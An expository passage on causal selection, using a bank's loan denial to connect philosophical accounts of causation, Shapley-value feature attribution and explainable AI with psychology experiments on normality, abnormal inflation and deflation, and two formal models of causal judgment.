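# Causal selection: why explanations name only a few of many causes

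## The many causes of one decision, and the basic terms

Causal selection is the habit of treating one or two of an event's many causes as "the" cause, or as more of a cause than the others, and leaving the rest as background. Philosophers have argued about it since at least John Stuart Mill in the 1840s, and psychologists now measure it in experiments. It matters in practice wherever one party owes another a reason, as in lending.

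Suppose a bank turns down an application for a car loan. The refusal depended on the applicant's card balances, the length of her credit history, her income, and the amount she asked for. It also depended on the cutoff score the bank had chosen, what the bank pays to borrow, a credit bureau matching the right file to her name, and her applying at all. If the bank uses a scoring system, the refusal also depended on the repayment records of many other people, which determined how many points each answer on the form is worth. If any of these had been different enough, the bank might not have turned her down.

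She gets a letter with a few lines of reasons. United States credit law requires a lender to state its principal reasons for a denial, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes sample letters that lenders can copy. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes a form with 23 reasons to tick, from "length of employment" to "bankruptcy", plus a line for "other". The sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring gives only four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report. Official guidance also suggests stopping at about four. The letter mentions the strangers in a sentence about "repayment histories of large numbers of customers", but doesn't list them among the reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest box if it used some other factor. But it need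 not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

### Learning, judging and selecting

Identifying all the causes of an event is a different task from selecting the few that an explanation names. Quillien and Lucas illustrate the difference with a forest fire in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*. Lightning strikes a dead tree, there is oxygen in the air, and the forest burns.

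Someone first has to learn how fires work: a spark ignites dry wood if there is oxygen to feed the flame. In the loan case, this means learning the bank's rule, which the bank can look up but the applicant usually can't. The second step is to judge, yes or no, whether each factor had a causal influence on the particular fire. The lightning and the oxygen did, but the color of the trees and the fact that it was Tuesday did not. The last step is selection. People say that the lightning caused the fire and leave out the oxygen, even though the forest would not have burned without it.

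Quillien and Lucas point out that a rational agent could know the complete causal story of the fire and still have no view on whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. That judgment must therefore depend on something besides the mechanism. They separate working out the causal story from choosing among the causes for analysis, and don't claim that the mind does one after the other. People's choice of causes is regular enough for psychologists to build models that predict it, although, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), Mill thought it capricious and the philosopher David Lewis had "nothing to say" about its principles.

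Selection also comes in degrees. Experimenters often ask participants to rate how much each factor caused the outcome, instead of asking them to pick one. This rating is called causal strength. It applies to a single outcome, such as a particular fire, and differs from the strength of a general relationship, such as the one between smoking and cancer.

### Dependence, equations and interventions

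The obvious test for the yes-or-no judgment is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a version in which, for two distinct events c and e that both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c.

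In Lewis's version of the test, we keep the past as it was, make the smallest change that removes the supposed cause, and work out what would follow. Suppose the applicant's card balances had been low. We may not reason that she must then have had a better-paid job, and that the better job would have got her the loan. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking.

Lewis also knew that causation can occur without dependence. Suppose two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second sees her fire and holds back. Her shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died without it because the second assassin would have fired. Lewis handled such cases by counting a chain of dependences as causation. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has stood down, and the bullet in mid-flight depends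 on the first assassin having taken aim.

A structural model makes this sort of reasoning mechanical. It consists of variables, which can take different values, and equations that fix how each variable depends on others. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

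The knob, the igniter, the gas connection and the meat are exogenous variables because their values come from outside the model. The other variables are endogenous because the equations determine their values. With the gas connected, the knob at its highest setting of 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done.

An intervention overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. The modeler replaces the equation for Flame with "Flame = 1" and solves again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because changing the flame affects the meat but not the knob. This is how the model implements Lewis's ban on backtracking.

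We can also define causal relevance in terms of interventions. A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if intervening to change it could change the outcome when the other factors are suitably held fixed.

These equations have no variable for oxygen, though the grill needs it. The modeler has assumed that there is enough. So some causes are left out before anyone asks for a reason, when the modeler decides which factors get a variable.

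### Three lending rules

A small invented lender is enough to fix the remaining terms. It looks at up to three facts about an applicant. U is 1 if her card balances are high, which is true of 40% of applicants. H is 1 if her credit history is short, which is true of 10%. D is 1 if she has missed a payment. U and H are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. (Real credit files would probably break that assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic clean.)

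| Rule | The lender denies if | Equation | Share of applicants denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-rule | U and H | Denial = U × H | 4% |
| Either-rule | U or H | Denial = max(U, H) | 46% |
| Mixed rule | (U and H) or D | Denial = max(U × H, D) | 4%, plus everyone else with a missed payment |

Psychologists call the both-rule conjunctive because the outcome needs both factors, and the either-rule disjunctive because either factor is enough. The mixed rule nests a conjunction inside a disjunction. The both-rule has the same structure and odds as a game of chance in Quillien and Lucas, where a player draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if the first is green (a 10% chance) and the second is blue (a 40% chance).

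Under the both-rule, the lender denies a loan to an applicant with high balances and a short credit history. If a relative paid off her cards overnight, that would be an intervention on U, setting it to 0 while leaving the length of her history unchanged, and the lender would approve the loan. A longer history would also have led to approval, so her denial depends on each factor.

Under the either-rule, the relative's money would not prevent the denial, because the short history is enough for one. A longer history would not prevent it either while the balances stay high. Applied to each factor in turn, the but-for test therefore implies that neither caused the denial. The definition of causal relevance avoids this result because each of H and U decides the outcome when the other is held at 0.

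That definition depends heavily on what "suitably" means. Consider the mixed rule and an applicant with high balances, a long history and a missed payment. Her balances would matter if the other inputs were set to a short history and no missed payment. In her actual case, the missed payment alone produced the denial. U is relevant to the rule, but it is hard to see how it contributed to this denial. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, among others, have written formal definitions of causation in particular cases, and much of the difficulty is in specifying which imagined settings count.

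### Scores for every input

When software makes the decision, other software often explains it. Much of that explaining is feature attribution, which gives each input of the model a number for its share in one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this as the narrow task of splitting a single prediction into contributions, and distinguishes it from explanation, a wider category that includes rules, examples and counterfactuals.

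A leading approach uses an idea from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the joint output or cost of a group of players among its members. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain that the model serves as the cost function, the inputs as the players, and the scores as the players' shares. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought a family of earlier methods under this scheme and named their version SHAP.

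The procedure starts from a baseline, a comparison case or population, whose choice can change the scores a good deal. Switch the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the applicant's values, and write down how far the output moves at each switch. How far it moves for a given input depends on which inputs have already switched. So repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. That average is the input's Shapley value:

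φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. For a single comparison case, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

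In any one order the movements take the output from where it stood at the baseline to where it stands for the applicant, so they add up to the gap between the two. The averages must do so as well:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = (output for the applicant) − (output for the baseline)

Sundararajan and Najmi call this property "efficiency", Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy", and Sarpong and Commey call it "completeness".

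This example applies the method to the mixed rule, comparing an applicant who has all three marks against her with a baseline applicant who has none. A denial counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The three inputs can come in six orders. D changes the approval to a denial whenever it comes first or second, because neither U nor H is enough alone. That covers four orders. In the other two, D comes last, and the credit goes to whichever of U and H comes second. D therefore scores 4/6, and U and H score 1/6 each. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between approval and denial.

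All three inputs have a score, but the scores don't single out one input as the reason. A model with sixty inputs could produce sixty scores in the same way. When the baseline is a single comparison case, an input scores zero if the model never uses it or if the applicant matches the baseline on it. But a variant of the Shapley value that relies on correlations in the training data can give nonzero scores to inputs the model never uses. When Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, the model used three of the ten available inputs, and this variant gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

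At best, then, the method makes something like the yes-or-no judgment and attaches weights. The lender still has to cut the list down for a letter, which is a separate step called truncation.

One could select causes by reporting only the inputs with the top few Shapley values. This works if those inputs are also the ones that people would rate as strong causes, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Under the both-rule, with the same clean baseline, U and H each score exactly one half, so their scores give no basis for choosing between them.

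A second gap is that substituting baseline values is an intervention on the model's inputs, so it doesn't predict what would happen in the applicant's life if she paid off her cards. Paying them off might also change other entries in her file. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

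### How selection reached explainable AI

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, took up the psychology of selection largely through one survey, which began to circulate in 2017. The survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller objected that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. One of his main findings was that people select explanations. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at choosing one or two causes from a possibly infinite list.

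Another of his findings helps show how they do this. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and that alternative narrows the answer. Suppose the applicant under the both-rule asks why the bank turned her down but approved her sister, who has equally high balances and a long history. The answer is her short history. If she asks the same question about an approved cousin with an equally short history and low balances, the answer is her high balances, though neither the rule nor her application has changed.

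Miller concluded that causal attribution alone is not explanation. For many AI systems he thought it the easy part, because the software can read the causes directly from the model. His evidence comes overwhelmingly from people explaining things to other people, and he applies it to software by arguing that users will expect from artificial agents the kind of explanation they expect from each other. That seems plausible for a system that holds a conversation. It is less clear for a form letter from a bank, although a person still has to read and interpret the letter.

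Miller also collected the criteria by which people choose among causes, and one of them is abnormality. Under the both-rule, the Shapley value left the high balance and the short history tied, but people using that criterion would choose the short history because only one applicant in ten has one, while four in ten have high balances.

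## Mutability and normality: unusual and rule-breaking factors are picked as causes

Under the both-rule, a denial depends equally on the short history and the high balances. If people still pick the short history because it is rarer, the preference must come from how they think about the case. One long line of research traces this preference to how people imagine events turning out differently.

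### Undoing a fatal accident

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, gave students a story about Mr Jones, a banking executive driving home from work. He brakes for an amber light, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs charges into the intersection and kills him. In the days that follow, his family keep thinking "If only...", and the students had to finish the thought.

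The story came in two versions. In the route version, which 62 students read, Mr Jones left the office at his regular time but drove home along the shore to enjoy the view. In the time version, which 61 students read, he left early to do some chores and took his regular road. Readers of the route version also learned that he sometimes left early, and readers of the time version learned that he sometimes drove along the shore. The table counts each student's first answer.

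| What the student changed | Route version | Time version |
|---|---|---|
| His route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| His stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy being there | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The columns add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the number of students. The discrepancy is too small to affect the pattern.)

Of the 59 students who changed the route or the time, 49 changed whichever had been unusual that day. The effect was much stronger for the route than for the time, and more than half of all answers involved neither.

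Kahneman and Tversky compared these changes to cross-country skiing. A downhill change removes something surprising from the story, an uphill change adds something surprising, and a horizontal change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. Students mostly made downhill changes. Nobody made a horizontal change, such as having Mr Jones reach the intersection two or three seconds earlier, though this would have saved him. The two vehicles' arrival at the same instant was presumably the least likely condition for the crash, so people don't simply remove whatever was most improbable.

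People also tend to imagine changes to the person they are thinking about. In another version, readers learned that the boy, Tom, had quarrelled with his father, grabbed the car keys from a table and driven off. Of the students who completed "If only..." on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68% imagined him absent from the scene. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) built a general theory on such results. Its central notion is mutability, or how easily people imagine a fact having been otherwise. According to the theory, an event prompts people to think of alternatives after it has happened, some remembered and some imagined. These alternatives keep the event's immutable features and vary the mutable ones. The event seems abnormal when they come to mind easily.

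This makes abnormality different from low probability. An event that nobody expected can still seem normal if it doesn't bring any strong alternative to mind. Kahneman and Miller also concluded that people credit a mutable feature with more causal effect than an equally potent feature that is harder to imagine away.

### Which facts people find easy to change

The preference for changing exceptions also appears in judgments of regret. Kahneman and Miller described two men who each gave a hitchhiker a ride and were robbed. One man almost never picked up hitchhikers, while the other often did. Of 138 respondents, 88% expected the first man to feel more regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* reports preregistered studies with 684 participants that replicated this finding and a similar one about a car accident.

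People also find it easier to mentally undo actions than failures to act. Kahneman and Miller's respondents read about two investors who each missed out on $1,200. Mr George had sold the better stock and bought the worse one. Mr Paul had considered buying the better stock but kept the worse one. Asked who felt greater regret, 92% chose Mr George. Kahneman and Miller suggested that this is because it is easier to imagine not doing something one did than to imagine doing something one didn't do.

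People also tend to imagine changing things that the person involved could control. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes an experiment about a friend who can win some chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy sum and the other a hard one, and she gets the hard one and fails. When participants imagined how things could have gone differently, they tended to say "if only she had chosen the other envelope". They could have imagined a different time limit or given her a pen and paper, but she had no control over those.

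The effect of order in time depends on how the events are related. Kahneman and Miller asked people to quickly replace one of the letters in XF with another consonant. Most replaced the F, which suggests that the later of two events is easier to change. According to Byrne's review, this holds for events that merely follow one another, but when each event causes the next, people tend to change the first one.

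These tendencies can conflict. In a card-game experiment that Kahneman and Miller report, people had to change one card so that the losing player would win instead. They mostly strengthened the losing hand, although the winning hand was more exceptional. Their preference for imagining an improvement outweighed their tendency to make exceptional things ordinary. The loan applicant's case also contains a conflict, because her short history is the rarer fact but she has more control over her credit card balances.

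### Undoing an event and naming its cause

People don't seem to find causes simply by undoing events, because the fact they undo most readily is often not the one they call the cause. Byrne describes studies in which a drunk driver swerves into a man who is driving home by an unusual route. Participants tended to say that the crash wouldn't have happened if the man had taken his regular route, but they tended to name the drunk driver as the cause.

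The envelope experiment shows the same split within a single story. Participants usually cited the choice of envelope when their explanation had to begin "it wouldn't have happened if...". When it had to begin "it happened because...", they mentioned the 30-second limit, the lack of pen and paper, or the friend's poor mathematics. They then named things outside her control as often as things within it.

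Byrne proposes that people consider the same set of possibilities in both tasks but choose from it differently. When asked what could have prevented an outcome, they look for something easy to change, and when asked why it happened, they look for a strong cause, one that occurs together with the outcome. This is plausible, but it means we can't predict which cause someone will name from mutability alone, without knowing which question they are answering. For example, the "reasons" listed in a denial letter could describe what caused the denial or what could have prevented it.

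Another difference is that the drunk driver broke the law, whereas taking the scenic route is unusual but not forbidden.

### The professor and the pens

The word "normal" covers both cases. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, separate two kinds of norm. A statistical norm concerns how often something happens, so a very cold day in July violates one. A prescriptive norm concerns what ought to happen. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws, institutional policies, and standards for how a machine or organ should work. Interrupting a speaker violates a prescriptive norm even in a department where everyone does it.

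Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people merge the two kinds of norm into a single judgment of how normal something is. They suggest that each kind is a rough guide to the other. If many people do something, it probably isn't terrible, and if something is the best thing to do, people will probably do it. Normality is also partly comparative. It matters whether one factor is more normal than another, even if both are fairly unusual.

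Their main example is a story that Knobe had tested with a colleague. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated email reminders. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

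Participants rated their agreement with one of two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem." Professors and administrative assistants both usually took pens, so frequency can't easily explain the gap, and the obvious difference is the rule against professors taking them. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, cite a follow-up in which professors were also allowed to take pens. Participants were then significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem.

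Hitchcock and Knobe explain the ratings by proposing that when something abnormal happens, people think about what would have happened if something more normal had taken its place. If the outcome would have been different, they judge the abnormal event to be a cause. In this story, people imagine that the professor left the pens alone and the receptionist had one when she needed it. She would also have had a pen if the assistant hadn't taken one, but people are less likely to think of that.

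Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people have a concept of cause that favors unusual and rule-breaking factors because it directs attention to good places to intervene. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided the rejection by getting a different reviewer or by writing with hardly any "and"s. Only getting a different reviewer is likely to help with the next paper, because few reviewers care about "and". For moral rules, they argue that it is better to stop someone from doing something wrong than to make an innocent person compensate for it.

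For machines and workplaces, the argument is that changing something that is working as it should can have side effects. In another story, Lauren's job is to oil a factory's machines, and Jane's isn't. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have prevented this too, but sending her to do it might disrupt her own work. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown was 3.34, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

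Hitchcock and Knobe don't claim that people consciously look for the best intervention or always find it. In the loan case, people might pick the applicant's short credit history as the cause because it is statistically unusual, but she can do little about it except wait. Paying down her balances might get her a loan sooner, even though high balances are common.

A rival explanation is that people want to blame the professor and adjust their causal judgments to fit. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this with 3,422 people, using two stories in which blame seems out of place. In one, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist also signs off, and the patient recovers. Agreement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery averaged 3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist's. In the other, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire both touch its battery,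 though only the black wire is supposed to. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire.

The wire result is the more convincing of the two. The doctor's average rating of 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average didn't quite agree that his decision caused the recovery, though they disagreed more strongly about the pharmacist.

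Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, tested whether rule-breaking affects causal judgments when no people are involved and the outcome hasn't happened yet. Their 275 participants watched videos of balls colliding and rolling toward a goal, sometimes past a movable paddle. Before each video they learned a rule, such as that the balls were not supposed to collide. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants had to choose what would cause it to get there. They chose the collision or the paddle's movement more often when it broke the rule. In one of the three videos, however, most people chose the paddle's movement even when the collision broke the rule, perhaps because they had rarely seen the paddle move.

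### When the outcome needs both factors, and when either is enough

In the pen story, the problem arises only because both people take a pen. The wires example has the same structure. In such cases, people rate a factor as more of a cause when it is abnormal, an effect called abnormal inflation.

Icard and colleagues used a formal model of causal judgment to predict that the tendency to pick unusual factors as causes would reverse when either of two factors alone would be enough to produce the outcome. In two experiments, they found this reversal, called abnormal deflation, in which people rate the more unusual factor as less of a cause.

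In one story, a professor applies to two university committees for new computers, and both approve. When she needs both approvals, people agree more strongly that the budget committee's approval caused her to get the computers if that committee almost never approves anything than if it almost always does. When one approval is enough, the committee that rarely approves gets less of the credit. The view that people consult imagined alternatives predicted this second effect, called deflation, before anyone had seen it, so the effect is better evidence for that view than if the explanation had been made up afterward.

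These experiments compared "almost always" with "almost never". Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, also tested intermediate probabilities. In their story, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes without looking. In the first experiment, he needs a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right to win a dollar. He draws both and wins. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win.

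Pictures of the boxes showed the chance of each draw. Morris and colleagues varied both chances from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, which made 100 combinations. The 999 participants gave 4,964 ratings, or about 50 for each combination. In the second experiment, either ball was enough to win, and 1,013 participants gave 5,039 ratings.

| | Both balls needed | Either ball enough |
|---|---|---|
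| Green ball becomes rarer | Its rating rises | Its rating falls |
| Blue ball becomes rarer | The green ball's rating falls | The green ball's rating rises slightly |

The top row confirms both inflation and deflation, but inflation was uneven. It was weak while the chance of a green ball lay between 30% and 80%, and it disappeared when the blue ball was certain, unless the green ball was certain too. Average ratings stayed mostly near the middle of the scale because people disagreed a good deal about how much of a cause the green ball was. Individual ratings were spread across the whole scale, and the green ball's rarity shifted their average.

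The lender's rules have the same two structures. The applicant described earlier has both high balances and a short history, and the short history is rarer. If people judge loans as they judge Joe's game, they will tend to rate the short history as the stronger cause under the both-rule and the high balances as the stronger cause under the either-rule, even though her file is the same. An applicant who doesn't know which rule the bank uses can't tell which factor a well-informed person would name.

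### How one violation changes another factor's rating

In the bottom row of the table, the green ball's rating changes although nothing about the ball itself has changed. When an outcome requires two factors and one of them is abnormal, people rate the other as less of a cause. Psychologists call this causal superseding.

In one of two experiments that Icard and colleagues describe, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector that responds only when two people are present. Suzy breaks no rule, but participants rated her as less of a cause of the detector going off when Billy wasn't supposed to be in the room than when he was.

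The other experiment used chance instead of rules. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and he wins if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. The total must be more than 2 in one version (a 35 in 36 chance) and more than 11 in the other (a 1 in 36 chance). In both versions he gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when he needed the unlikely roll.

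In both experiments, superseding disappeared when either factor alone was enough. Morris and colleagues instead found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the green ball's rating falling as the blue ball became more common. Part of this came from cases where the blue ball was certain, but the effect remained when they left those cases out.

Inflation and superseding also affect each other. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested stories in which either factor, both or neither violated a norm. They used 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for stories about organs and machine parts, because they thought the interaction might be small. They found the predicted interaction. Applied to the pen case, this means that breaking the rule raises the professor's rating more if the assistant is breaking a rule too.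 Equally, the assistant's violation lowers the professor's rating less if the professor is also breaking a rule.

Because of superseding, a factor has no fixed causal strength that someone ranking reasons could report. Its rating depends on what else happened and how normal that was.

### What children choose

Adults' choices might seem too natural to need learning. Ozdemir and Walker (2025), in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, tested this with 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults. In the first of three experiments, participants saw toy stars that spun with different reliability. One spun every time they watched it, and another spun half the time. Some participants then saw a music box that needed two spinning stars, and others saw a box that needed only one. Both stars spun, the music played, and the participants had to choose which star was the reason.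 (For another group neither star spun and no music played, which reverses the roles of the two boxes.)

When the outcome needed both factors, 78% of the adults chose the abnormal one, but when either was enough, 79% chose the normal one. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the normal factor, whichever box they saw. They may have disliked unreliable stars, so the second experiment used one star that worked three times in four and another that worked once in four. This time 30 of 32 children chose the normal factor.

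The third experiment replaced the music box with fans that pushed balls toward a goal, so that children could see how the outcome came about. This time, their choices depended on the structure. They chose the abnormal fan 43% of the time when both fans were needed to reach the goal, and only 6% of the time when either was enough. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism may help children imagine the alternatives. However, the 43% was no different from chance, and each percentage comes from fewer than 20 children. Across the experiments, more than half of the children first answered "both" and chose one only when pressed.

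Rule-breaking seems to matter to children at an earlier age than rarity does. Ozdemir and Walker describe a 2016 study that turned the pen case into a story about a bear, who may take pens, and a hedgehog, who may not. Five-year-olds, like adults, tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. When the hedgehog didn't know the rule, the children still tended to say this, but the adults did not. If children respond to broken rules before they respond to rare events, they may not start out with a single scale of normality for both, even if adults later treat the two alike. Alternatively, young children may just match a bad outcome with a bad character.

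### Oxygen, and rules that everyone breaks

Oxygen is the standard example of a cause that people leave out when they explain a fire. A normality account explains the omission, since oxygen is always present and its absence is hard to imagine. Kahneman and Miller state the rule that a default value can't be a cause. Icard and colleagues imagine a place where people strike matches all the time, but there is a fire only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. There, it would sound natural to say that the oxygen caused the fire.

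The results from Joe's game suggest that people judge a factor that is always present differently from one that is very common. When Joe needed both balls, the green ball's rating dropped sharply as its chance went from 90% to 100%. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the trend from the other cases predicted about 0.42 at 100%, but the actual average was 0.27. When either ball was enough, the rating showed no such drop and tended to rise as the green ball became more common. So people dismiss a constant factor when it needs something else to produce the outcome, as oxygen needs a spark, but not when it is enough by itself.

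A factor does not have to be rare to be picked as a cause. Kahneman and Miller noted that people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or a woman, though none of these is unusual. They suggested that people assume a middle-aged man as the default driver and rarely explain driving by that. Counting how often each factor occurs would not reliably identify the default, because what people take for granted may not match the statistics and may include a prejudice.

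The two kinds of norm conflict when something is common but forbidden. Icard and colleagues cite a version of the pen case designed to test this. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. When one of each took a pen that morning, the assistant's action was rare but permitted, and the professor's was routine but forbidden. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

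In that story, the rule counted for more than the frequency. A single scale could still account for this, but it would have to weight the two kinds of norm, and Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine them. Without the weights, the theory makes no firm prediction when the norms conflict. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that even in several variations on one simple scenario, two normality-based theories fail to match ordinary people's judgments.

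People also disagree about which prescriptive norms are right, so two people can know all the same facts and still select different causes. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts intended to end a pregnancy.

Lending could produce a conflict of this kind if a lender denied applications only when the applicant had both a missed payment and a short credit history, in a market where missed payments are common and short histories are rare. Going by frequency alone, people would pick the short history as the cause of a denial. But only the missed payment breaks an agreement, so if the pen result carries over, most people would name the missed payment.

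## Two models of how people weigh causes

Abnormal inflation and deflation are regular enough that psychologists have tried to capture both in a single formula, and two such formulas have done well. Both assume that people judge a cause by imagining other ways things could have gone, and that likely alternatives come to mind more often than unlikely ones. They differ in what they assume people then work out from those alternatives.

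### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggested that people sample imagined situations at random, with probabilities that reflect how normal the situations are. Icard and colleagues developed this idea into the necessity-sufficiency model.

Suppose someone wonders whether a factor C caused an outcome E. She imagines a situation, in which C may be absent or present. If C is absent, she asks whether it was necessary: would removing it have prevented the outcome, with everything else as it actually was? If C is present, she asks whether it is sufficient: would it produce the outcome, with the other factors varying as they usually do? Causal strength, K, is the average answer over many such imaginings:

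K = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here P(C) is how often she imagines C as present, which in the simplest version equals how often C really occurs. K then depends mostly on necessity when C is rare and on sufficiency when C is common.

If the outcome needs both C and another factor A, then C was necessary, so necessity is 1. C is sufficient whenever A is present, so sufficiency is P(A):

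K = (1 − P(C)) + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A))

K falls as C becomes more common, an effect called abnormal inflation, and rises as A becomes more common, which is called causal superseding. (Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* gives the same formula but mistakenly says that K rises as C becomes more common, even though P(C) has a minus sign in the formula.) The formula also multiplies P(C) by P(A), so C's rarity makes more difference when A is rare too. Gill and colleagues tested for this interaction and found it.

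If either factor alone is enough to produce the effect, removing C would not have prevented it, so C's necessity is 0. Its sufficiency is 1, so K equals P(C). The more common factor therefore gets the higher score, a pattern called abnormal deflation.

Woodward is impressed by these predictions but wants to know why this particular weighting works. An older measure by Judea Pearl also combines necessity and sufficiency. It weights necessity by how often the cause and the outcome both occur, and sufficiency by how often both are absent. The result is the probability that the cause is both necessary and sufficient, which seems sensible to track. It is harder to say what K measures, but K reproduces deflation and Pearl's measure does not.

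### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed that causal judgment serves to find "portable" causes, roughly those that would still lead to the outcome if the circumstances had been somewhat different. Oxygen is a poor candidate for the cause of a fire because in most situations it doesn't lead to one.

In Quillien's counterfactual effect size model, people imagine many situations, work out how much the outcome would change in each if someone intervened on C, and average the results. The model then multiplies this average by the standard deviation of C (a measure of how much C varies) and divides it by the standard deviation of the outcome. When nothing influences both C and the outcome, the result equals their correlation across the imagined situations.

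Quillien and Lucas see this as simpler than the necessity-sufficiency model because it requires only one kind of imagining. A cause that was necessary in the actual case, or that would be sufficient in most other cases, tends to correlate with the outcome, so people wouldn't need to check for each property separately.

### The two models applied to the lender

In the running example, 40% of applicants have high balances and 10% have short histories. Of 100 typical applicants, 4 have both, 36 have only high balances, 6 have only a short history, and 54 have neither.

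The both-rule denies 4 of the 10 applicants with short histories and none of the other 90, a difference of 40 percentage points. It denies 4 of the 40 applicants with high balances and none of the other 60, a difference of 10 points. Adjusting these differences for how much each factor varies gives correlations with denial of 0.61 for short histories and 0.25 for high balances.

The either-rule denies all 40 applicants with high balances and 6 of the other 60, a difference of 90 percentage points. It denies all 10 with short histories and 36 of the other 90, a difference of 60 percentage points. The correlation with denial is 0.88 for high balances and 0.36 for short histories.

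Under the both-rule, K is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 for the high balances and 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94 for the short history. Under the either-rule, each factor's K equals its frequency.

| | K | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both-rule: high balances | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Both-rule: short history | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Either-rule: high balances | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Either-rule: short history | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The two models use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Both models rank the short history first under the both-rule and the high balances first under the either-rule.

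The models make different predictions about some details of Joe's game, in which Morris and colleagues varied the chances of drawing a green and a blue ball. When either ball was enough to win, the green ball's rating fell slightly as the blue ball became more common. The correlation also falls, but K stays the same because it depends only on the green ball.

When Joe needed both balls, the green ball's rating dropped sharply once a green ball was certain. A factor that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the correlation model gives it no causal strength in this case, and the factor's score falls steeply as it approaches certainty. K declines in a straight line, with no such drop. But the certain green ball's average rating was still well above the bottom of the scale, so the correlation model's prediction of zero is too low.

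### Staying close to what happened

The figures for the lender are based on the assumption that people imagine applicants at random and ignore the actual applicant. That seems wrong. Most applicants have low balances and a long history, but someone asking why this applicant was turned down is unlikely to think mainly about people with nothing in common with her.

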